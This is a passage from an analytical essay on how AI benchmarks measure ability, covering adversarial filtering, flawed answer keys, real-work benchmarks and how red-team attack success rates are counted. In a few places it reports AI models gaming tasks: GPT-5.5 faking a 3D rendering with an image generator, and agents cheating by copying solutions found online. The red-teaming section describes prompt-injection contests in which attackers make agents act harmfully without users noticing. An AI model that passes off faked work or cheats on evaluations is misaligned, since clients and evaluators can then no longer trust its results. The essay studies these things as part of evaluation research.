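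An easy test also needs more questions to detect the same proportional drop in errors. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, compare an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Both remove a twentieth of the remaining errors. A few thousand questions are typically enough to detect the first, but detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many.

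A second argument for these benchmarks is that they may last longer. Nie and colleagues wanted to add new rounds of questions as models improved. Each example costs around $1, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI, but Kiela and colleagues think this could be worth the extra money if the benchmark stays useful for longer.

They also argue that worst-case performance is much more interesting than average performance for systems that people will rely on in critical settings. People who try to fool a model can find weaknesses that its developers never thought to test. Dynabench measures how often they succeed, so it is a live search for weaknesses as well as a way of collecting challenge sets. This success rate can be a fairer way to compare models than accuracy on the saved questions, provided that equally skilled people put the same effort into attacking each model.

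Kiela and colleagues would ideally combine adversarial questions with natural examples to cover both average and worst cases. They also suggest keeping the questions from earlier rounds, in case a new model has lost an ability that the latest round doesn't test.

### Different mistakes or fewer mistakes

Bowman and Dahl agree that the old benchmarks had become too easy, but they argue that model failure is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. Their main concern is that a new model can score well by making different mistakes from the adversary, even if it makes no fewer.

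Suppose model A fails 100 out of 1,000 questions, and researchers keep only those 100. Model B also fails 100 of the original questions, but only 40 of them are among those kept. Model C fails 150, of which 20 are among those kept.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | Accuracy on the 100 that A failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 60% |
| C | 85% | 80% |

The worst model now has the best score. Bowman and Dahl worry that researchers could deliberately gain this advantage, for example by avoiding the adversary's training data so that their model makes different mistakes from the adversary's.

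Filtering can also remove whole skills from a test. For example, if the adversary handles negation perfectly, filtering will remove every question that depends only on negation, and a later model that handles negation badly will lose no points for it. A benchmark should test all the skills the task requires, including those that current models have mastered.

Bowman and Dahl don't think natural data solves the problem either. The questions people ask a product, for example, depend on what they think it can do. Bowman and Dahl want larger or harder tests with carefully checked answers. They would also accept occasional contests to see how hard each model is to fool, kept separate from the main benchmark.

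### Changing the adversary changes the ranking

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of adversary matters. They used 18 language models and four benchmarks, two for natural language inference and two for commonsense reasoning. Each model served as the adversary in a modified version of AFLite that filtered only the test questions. The researchers then ran all 18 models on every filtered test and averaged the results over repeated runs.

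Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. On MNLI, another inference benchmark, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% when the strongest model acted as adversary. The commonsense tests also became harder, though most models still scored far above chance.

The rankings changed with the adversary, especially on the two inference benchmarks. A model usually fell several places when the test was filtered with the same underlying model, and never rose. On the commonsense tests, the stronger models still tended to do better, though their exact order varied.

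This instability could come from bias against the adversary or from noise. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several different models might reduce the bias. With a strong adversary, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on the inference tests, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places in the ranking. Adding questions would reduce this noise but would not remove the bias.

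*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains why extremely hard questions are poor at ranking models. Tasks that about half of systems pass are the most informative, while tasks that nearly all pass or nearly all fail add little. In the simplest statistical model of test questions, the information from a question is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.05 when *p* is 5%. Making a test harder therefore improves comparisons only until models answer about half the questions correctly.

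Phang and colleagues tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so their exact results may not apply to current systems. They also had less evidence on questions written by people. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, the RoBERTa model that had served as adversary scored markedly below chance, but only two of the models they tested had been adversaries in such datasets.

Later research using different methods supports the general concern about rankings. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, found that subtle edits aimed at one model could change the relative ranking of models on MMLU. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) shows that rankings can change without any adversary. It reports 100 simulations that built 1,000-question tests under four sampling schemes, including random sampling and the mix of topics on Chatbot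 Arena, a site where users compare models. The overall leaderboard could look similar even when individual models changed places and the preferred model changed.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a safety test for Japanese medical chatbots, checks for the opposite bias, an advantage for the model families that helped filter its questions. These families scored higher, but the paper attributes this to the strong Claude and GPT models among them. Only one exact model version appeared in both the filtering and the evaluation, so the check provides little evidence about bias in either direction.

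### Wrong answers accumulate

Phang and colleagues also found that in the two inference benchmarks, where five people had labelled each question, filtering with stronger adversaries left questions on which the labellers agreed less. The questions that AFLite deleted in its first pass had consistently high agreement. The remaining questions may have been difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

People can have good reasons to disagree about the answer to a test question. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. If a test accepts only the majority answer, a model might do well by predicting what most people say, without understanding the sentence any better. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such questions and having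 models predict the spread of answers.

Mislabelled questions are more damaging, because filtering selects for them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer in the key, and that a model fails all 50 because it never gives those wrong answers. If it answers 90% of the other 950 correctly, it fails another 95. Researchers who keep only the failures will have 145 questions, of which 34% are faulty. If the model instead gets 98% of the sound questions right, it fails only 19 of them, and 72% of the questions kept are faulty.

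In general, if a fraction *e* of the original questions have wrong keys and the model answers a fraction *a* of the sound ones correctly, the faulty share of the filtered set is

*e* / [*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)].

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Questions kept out of 1,000 | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 98% | 69 | 72% |

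The original test has the same 5% error rate in every row. But a perfect model would score only 28% on the last filtered set, and a model could score higher by learning the wrong answers. The problem is less severe if models sometimes match a wrong answer in the key by chance or make the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

Checking every question before adding it to the test can prevent much of this, and the Adversarial NLI figures show why checking is needed. Checkers failed to confirm 38% of the model's apparent errors in the first round and about 51% in the second and third rounds, which used stronger adversaries. The formula predicts this increase, but the passages also changed, and a question that two people did not confirm isn't necessarily wrong.

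### Audits of two difficult benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark made from real problems in open-source software, which a model solves by changing the code so that it passes a set of automated tests. The benchmark was not built from model failures, but as models improved, the problems they still failed became a set filtered by failure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions.

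The flawed problems had passed a review in 2024, in which three engineers checked each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept only 500. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of those 500. If the 362 problems that o3 did not often fail were all sound, flaws would be 3.6 times as common among the 138 that it often failed as in the whole benchmark.

The audit can't confirm that ratio, because OpenAI didn't check a comparable sample of problems that o3 solved. Such flaws should be rarer among those problems, since a model has trouble passing a test that rejects correct work. But OpenAI also believes the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training, and a model that has seen them could pass even an unfair test.

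OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. In eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, so the best model failed only about 144 of them. OpenAI has since done a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, looking for flaws in the tasks and their scoring.

Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that models failed. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools. FutureHouse used an AI system and human experts to check 321 chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's makers, later reported an error rate of 18% from its own check.

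Ríos attributes the errors to how the questions were selected. Rushed checking probably contributed too. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

How much the selection contributed to the final error rate of 29% depends on how many of the original submissions were flawed. If models could answer 90% of the sound submissions, an original error rate of only 4% would have produced that figure. If they could answer only half, the original rate would have to be about 17%. An audit of the rejected questions could help distinguish between these cases. In either case, a model's failure on a question from this benchmark is weak evidence of ignorance until someone has checked the benchmark's answer.

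### A hard subset that agrees with the full test

A difficult subset doesn't always distort comparisons. HealthBench tests how well models respond in conversations about health, and OpenAI chose the HealthBench Hard subset because models did poorly on it. The GPT-5.5 card gives results for five models. The main scores penalize long answers because length can raise a score without making the answer more useful.

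| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 34.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8 | 34.3 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9 | 25.4 | 39.6 |

All five models rank in the same order on the full test and the hard subset, but the hard subset separates some of them more clearly. GPT-5.2 leads GPT-5.5 by 0.3 points on the full test and by 2.8 on the hard subset.

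This case favours the subset because all five models come from one company and the two tests share conversations. Graders also check each response against several criteria, which makes the scoring less fragile than scoring with a single answer key. Still, the result shows that selecting difficult cases does not necessarily scramble a ranking.

OpenAI would have reached a different conclusion about its best health model by changing the users or the scoring, but switching to harder cases would have made very little difference. On HealthBench Professional, which covers what clinicians use the models for, GPT-5.5 moves from third place to first. Without the length penalty, GPT-5.1 would come first on the full test instead of last. The full and hard tests would then rank the top two models in different orders, though GPT-5 leads GPT-5.1 by only 0.2 points on the hard test.

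### Reporting a curve instead of an average

An average score alone doesn't show whether a model scored low because it is weak or because the test contains more hard questions. In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (2023), Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo proposed reporting accuracy separately at each level of difficulty. They measured a question's difficulty by how often a group of earlier systems got it wrong.

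Average accuracy, like the failure rate *R*(*D*), is a weighted average. It can be written as Σ *P*(*h*) · *A*(*h*), where *P*(*h*) is the share of questions at difficulty *h* and *A*(*h*) is the model's accuracy on them. If researchers make a test harder but pick the questions within each difficulty level at random, only *P* changes, apart from sampling error in *A*.

In a hypothetical example, an original test has 70% easy, 20% medium and 10% hard questions, while an adversarial version has 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard.

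| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average on the original test | Average on the adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 80% | 40% | 89.3% | 57.9% |
| B | 94% | 84% | 55% | 88.1% | 67.6% |

Model A is better on the original test, and model B is better on the adversarial one. This is because, as the curve shows, B is better at difficult questions but makes six times as many mistakes on easy ones.

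Mehrbakhsh and colleagues built harder versions of three image datasets by adding the most difficult images from a held-out part of the data, then trained and tested new models on them. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, a fairly strong model trained on the original images scored 77.1%. A model of the same design, trained and tested on a harder version, scored 69.1%. From its accuracy at each difficulty level, the researchers estimated that the second model would score 76.4% on the original test. It actually scored 76.7%, so nearly all of the eight-point drop came from the harder test.

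A weaker type of model fell from 43.2% to 26.6%. The curve's estimate of its score on the original test was 33.6%, close to the true 33.8%. The model had therefore become worse by more than nine points, and the harder test accounted for the rest of the drop.

The method failed when the researchers also changed which kinds of image appeared at each difficulty level. In one case with pictures of clothing, it estimated accuracy at 78.8% when the true figure was 75.0%. The same problem applies to Adversarial NLI, because people wrote its questions to fool particular models. These questions may differ from ordinary ones of the same difficulty, so accuracy on them can't simply be reweighted to recover the score on ordinary questions.

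A curve also can't show accuracy on questions that the filter has removed. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues left the easiest images out of one of the harder image sets. Models trained on that set usually became worse at easy images, sometimes much worse, but the researchers could see this only by using the original test.

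## Benchmarks sampled from real work

An evaluator who wants to know how well a system would do a job can take test cases from the job itself instead of looking for questions that models fail. Several groups have built benchmarks this way, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared some of them in February. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matched or beat a professional on 74% of tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent (a model that works on its own using software tools) matched or beat a professional on only 4% of projects. Both benchmarks draw on paid computer work, so a score on "real work" means little unless the reader knows which work it covers and how graders judged it.

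### What a representative benchmark needs

A benchmark needs six things to represent how difficult some kind of work is. Any one can be missing while the other five are present, as this hypothetical accounting test shows.

| What the benchmark needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A defined population of tasks | Nobody has decided whether "accounting" includes advising clients |
| A sampling rule | Accountants submit the tasks they are proudest of |
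| Weights | The test has as many company audits as invoices, though invoices are far more common |
| The context and tools a worker would have | The system can't open last year's accounts |
| A human baseline | Nobody knows how often accountants would fail the same tasks |
| Scoring that matches what a client would accept | The grader checks the totals but not whether anyone could follow the report |

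How a benchmark weights its tasks can matter as much as which tasks it includes. Suppose 90% of an accountant's tasks are routine and take half an hour, while 10% are complex and take ten hours. A system that succeeds on 95% of the routine tasks and 30% of the complex ones completes 88.5% of all tasks, but these account for only about 50% of the accountant's hours. The same system would score 62.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind. A client with one typical task cares about the share of tasks completed, while an employer planning next year's staffing cares more about the share of hours.

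A benchmark can also do well on one requirement and badly on another. Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote 480 tasks for APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, and placed them among irrelevant files, as in a real office. But Mercor then used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how far this moved the tasks away from actual work.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

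Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used US economic statistics to define their population. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP and picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each, for a total of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client from a price spreadsheet.

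Experts in the same occupation judge the results. They see the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a professional, and rank the pieces. Each comparison takes over an hour. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, Claude Opus 4.1 led at first with 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). That figure may be well out of date, but OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no newer GDPval score.

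The population is clear, but experts wrote the tasks instead of drawing them at random from a record of their work. Reviewers still rated the tasks 4.43 out of 5 on average for representativeness. The benchmark also weights every occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it.

The model also gets more help than a new employee would, because the prompt contains all the context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to identify the context it needed.

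A win rate can also be much lower than the share of work that a client would find usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-evaluate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time and acceptable but weaker roughly half the time, and they preferred it to the professional's work in the other 23% of ratings. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons and therefore lost at most 61%, so at most about 18% of its work was unusable by this standard.

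The 23% also shows how noisy the judgements are. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Random disagreement pulls win rates toward the middle, which raises weak models' scores and lowers strong models' scores.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model first. If *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time to review its work, *H* the time a person needs and *w* the win rate, then trying the model once and redoing the task whenever it loses takes on average

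*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

People needed 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing GPT-5's output took 109. With its win rate of 39%, the total is about 360 minutes, so a professional using GPT-5 works 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. GPT-5 produces the work about 90 times as fast as a person, but review and repair take up nearly all of the time saved.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of projects that freelancers had already done for clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They ruled out physical work, work whose results take time to appear, and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. They then recruited 358 freelancers, who sold them past projects for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of review and some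 additions from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation and data analysis.

The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and Mazeika and colleagues report that this matches a random sample of Upwork jobs. The mix of work is less representative because freelancers chose which projects to sell and because, as Brand and Burnham point out, the need to judge results by eye or ear favours multimedia work.

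Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost all projects fail. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers also audited every success, which is more reassuring.

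| Date of result | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Latest ranking | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported it as 16.1% at the time. In the latest ranking, from Scale Labs, GPT-6 Astra is behind Opus 5.5 at 20.83%, a difference of one project in 240.

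Weighting projects by price gives lower scores. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects at launch, but these were mainly cheaper ones, for which clients had paid $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

Better tools probably explain part of the rise since then. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But some of these upgrades were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, so better models probably explain much of the rise.

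The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate roughly matched the human rate of 3.3% on four earlier models, then tried it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. In one project, the client wanted a realistic picture of a bathroom modeled in 3D. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and faked the picture with an image generator. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file and comparing it with the picture.

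The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It would therefore be useful for choosing between models, but not for estimating how much freelance work a model could do.

### Difficulty measured in human time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

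The estimate comes from a curve. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and *H* is its horizon, the curve has the form

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b*(log *H* − log *t*),

where *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%. If *b* is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at an 80% chance of success, so the 80% horizon is only a quarter as long. A model with a two-hour horizon would then be 80% reliable only on half-hour tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws attention to this gap in METR's results.

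The curve may misrepresent how difficulty grows with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so progress isn't necessarily steady when the horizon doubles at a steady rate.

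Human time predicts AI success even less well outside software. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by the hours they took people, success rates did not fall as projects got longer. Agents failed at some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes. METR chose its tasks to indicate how well AI could help with AI research, and all of them can be scored automatically, so they are not a random sample of programmers' work.

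The estimates are weakest for long tasks. Timing specialists on work that lasts for days is expensive, so METR has measured human times for few of its longest tasks and estimates the rest. Errors in the estimated times carry over to the horizon. If a model completes half of the tasks that METR thinks take 20 hours, but people would need only 10, its horizon is 10 hours. Once a model completes nearly every task, there are also too few failures to locate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

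The measured horizon also depends on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of equal length, solves 40 without cheating, fails 40 and cheats on 20, perhaps by finding the solution online. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. The horizon would be longer than these tasks in the first case, shorter in the second and equal to their length in the third. In the experiment behind METR's *Research Update* (2025), the researchers discarded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

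### Passing the tests and passing review

That experiment, published in August 2025, mainly addressed a different problem, that code can pass automated tests and still be unfit to use. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge into the projects' main code. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, while the original tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours.

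Four passing submissions are too few to estimate a rate, and maintainers, rather than METR's staff, decide what these projects accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) describes a larger study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes addressing 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change.

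The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this baseline to account for the reviewers' strictness and inconsistency, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. With this adjustment, models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

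According to *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post about the study, requiring a maintainer's approval shortens the time horizon from 50 minutes to 8.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct code, which is the opposite kind of error. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI looked at problems that a model kept failing, while METR looked mostly at solutions that had passed. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

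The study measures how often a maintainer would accept an agent's first draft. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, so METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also ignored missing tests, which made the review easier for the agents. Approval appeared to be rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best of their time.

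### Failures and requests outside the sample

Average scores hide severe failures. In GDPval, a report with ugly formatting and a report that recommends fraud can each count as one loss. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses catastrophic, or at most 1.8% of all its work. By Patwardhan and colleagues' figures, trying GPT-5 first saves about $54 per task. At the 1.8% rate, those savings would be gone if one catastrophic mistake in ten got past the reviewer and each cost $30,000. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such costs.

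Benchmarks of this size can't measure failures that are much rarer. Even if none of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index ended in disaster, the upper bound on the disaster rate would still be 1.2%. The agents also work on a virtual computer, so they can't damage a client's live systems.

These benchmarks don't test deliberate misuse because their tasks come from professionals doing legitimate work, so a model that would write a phishing campaign for anyone who asked would lose no points for it.

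Both work benchmarks also leave out work that is hard to turn into a self-contained task. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge or proprietary software. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that involves clients or teams. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people at work the index doesn't cover.

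A sample can also go out of date because people change what they ask for as models improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. On a small but growing share of the days they worked, contributors produced changes that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These times are estimates by AI models, but they suggest a sample of programming tasks from early 2025 would miss some of what programmers now do.

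Better models can also make it harder to collect a new sample. METR ran a follow-up to an earlier randomised trial of how AI affects developers' speed. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study, so the true speedup was probably larger than the data showed. These developers presumably didn't want to do that work without AI.

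### The case for an imperfect sample

Despite these gaps, a score on a sample of real work supports a claim about work that someone wanted done. Opus 5.5's score means that evaluators thought a client would accept its work on 51 of 240 freelance projects (21%). The same score on a set of hard puzzles would support no comparable claim, because the puzzles aren't a sample of work that anyone paid for.

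Evaluators who know how much of the work a benchmark leaves out can also bound a system's success rate on all of the work. Suppose a benchmark fairly represents a share *c* of some kind of work, and a system succeeds on a share *r* of the benchmark. Its success rate on all the work is at least *cr*, if it fails at everything the benchmark leaves out, and at most *cr* + (1 − *c*), if it succeeds at everything left out. With *c* = 60% and *r* = 21%, the range is 13% to 53%. If the missing work is at least as hard for the system as the work in the benchmark, the upper bound falls to 21%. For a puzzle set that represents none of the work, *c* is zero and the range is 0% to 100%.

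Nobody knows *c* exactly, and people may struggle to agree on whether the missing work is harder. But they can investigate both questions, for example by counting how many jobs on a freelance site require meetings with the client.

Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores on these benchmarks rise, though mainly for delegating separate tasks. They don't think a high score would show that AI could take over whole professions, because people would still plan the work and check the results. METR's trials are consistent with this. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, when benchmark scores were much higher, METR thought newer models were speeding developers up.

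## Adversarial testing of deployed systems

A sample of legitimate work doesn't show how a system responds to people who are trying to make it do harm. To find out, developers and outside testers attack the system themselves, a practice called red teaming. Red teams once mostly described weaknesses for engineers to fix. Now they often also report an attack success rate, which people use to rank models or to decide whether a new safeguard works.

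### How a red-team exercise produces a number

Testers choose a threat model, such as an attacker with an ordinary account and no access to the model's inner workings. They write or borrow harmful requests and set a limit on messages, hours or money. They need a grader to decide which replies count as successful attacks, and a rule for combining many attempts into one figure.

The same test results can produce a small or a large number, depending on how testers combine them. Suppose testers make 20 attempts at each of 50 requests, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, all on the same six requests. The success rate is 3% per attempt and 12% per request. If testers record only whether any attempt succeeded, a count of broken models would include this one.

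Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI security, ran a contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in which the public attacked 22 language models acting as agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* summarizes Gray Swan's public testing as a 100% attack success rate, with about one violation in every 25 chats. The 3.4% and 100% rates are compatible because attackers can break every agent while failing in most conversations.

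Success rates also depend on what counts as a successful attack. In a later Gray Swan contest on prompt injection, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing (Dziemian 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% per attempt for the 13 models tested. If the organisers had also counted attacks that the user could see, the rates could only have been higher.

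### Attack budgets

If each independent attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Two companies with equally robust models could therefore report 1% and 63% if one measures success per attempt and the other measures it over 100 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, so this formula can't reliably convert results from one attempt budget to another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for one model at three budgets. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

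| Attempts | Measured success rate | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If *pᵢ* is the chance that one attempt succeeds against target *i*, the success rate after *k* attempts is the average over all targets of

1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ.

For a given average *pᵢ*, this is largest when all targets are equally hard. When a few targets are easy to break and others almost never break, extra attempts are wasted on the easy ones and rarely help on the hard ones.

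The ranking of two models by vulnerability can depend on how many attempts an attacker makes per request. If model X has a 1% chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the request, and model Y always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest, then Y looks five times as vulnerable as X after one attempt. After ten attempts, X has complied with 9.6% of requests, almost twice Y's rate. After 100, X has complied with 63% and Y still with only 5%.

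Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found something similar within a single model. They sent it 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the replies are. The average success rate per attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures. But the success rates of individual prompts became much more spread out, and retrying is more useful when a prompt sometimes works than when it always or never does. A developer who tested each prompt only once could miss this difference.

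Allowing more attempts also magnifies the effect of the grader's mistakes, as OpenAI noted about its worst-case scores. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one safe reply in 200, its mistakes are independent, and one flag in 100 attempts counts as a break. It would then report breaks on 39% of requests for a model that never complies. Testers can reduce this problem by having a separate scorer pick the most promising reply and giving the final grader only that one. The result then also depends on how well the scorer chooses, just as an attacker with 100 answers would depend on picking the right one to trust.

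### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and her co-authors compare red teaming to a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive for three years on a new drug and 40% on the old one, doctors treat those percentages as estimates for a wider population of patients. Nobody would accept a comparison between two-year survival on the new drug and three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and her colleagues argue that red-teaming studies often make similarly mismatched comparisons.

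In their account, an attack success rate is an estimate of an attack success probability, which depends on a threat model with three parts:

- success criteria, which say exactly what kinds of reply count as undesirable
- a distribution of harmful goals, from which the test requests should be a sample
- conditions, including the attacker's resources and knowledge, and whether the attacker developed the attack on this model or on a different one

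The rule for combining attempts determines which probability the testers estimate, such as the chance that a single attempt succeeds or the chance that at least one of 50 does.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The probabilities behind them must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the rates must accurately measure those probabilities (measurement validity). A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't fix a biased grader or make two different budgets equivalent. Accurate measurement alone isn't enough either. In their example, researchers could define an undesirable reply as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

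Developers test for prompt injection and report the results so differently that a buyer can't use the published results to rank the companies. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, including coding and web browsing. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 only on its connections to outside services, using known attacks. Meta used a public set of 97 tasks, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

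The conditions are easier to meet when one tester runs all the tests. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that scores each system with and without attacks, using the same criteria. The difference between the two scores shows how much the attacks weaken the system, although it depends on which attacks MLCommons chose.

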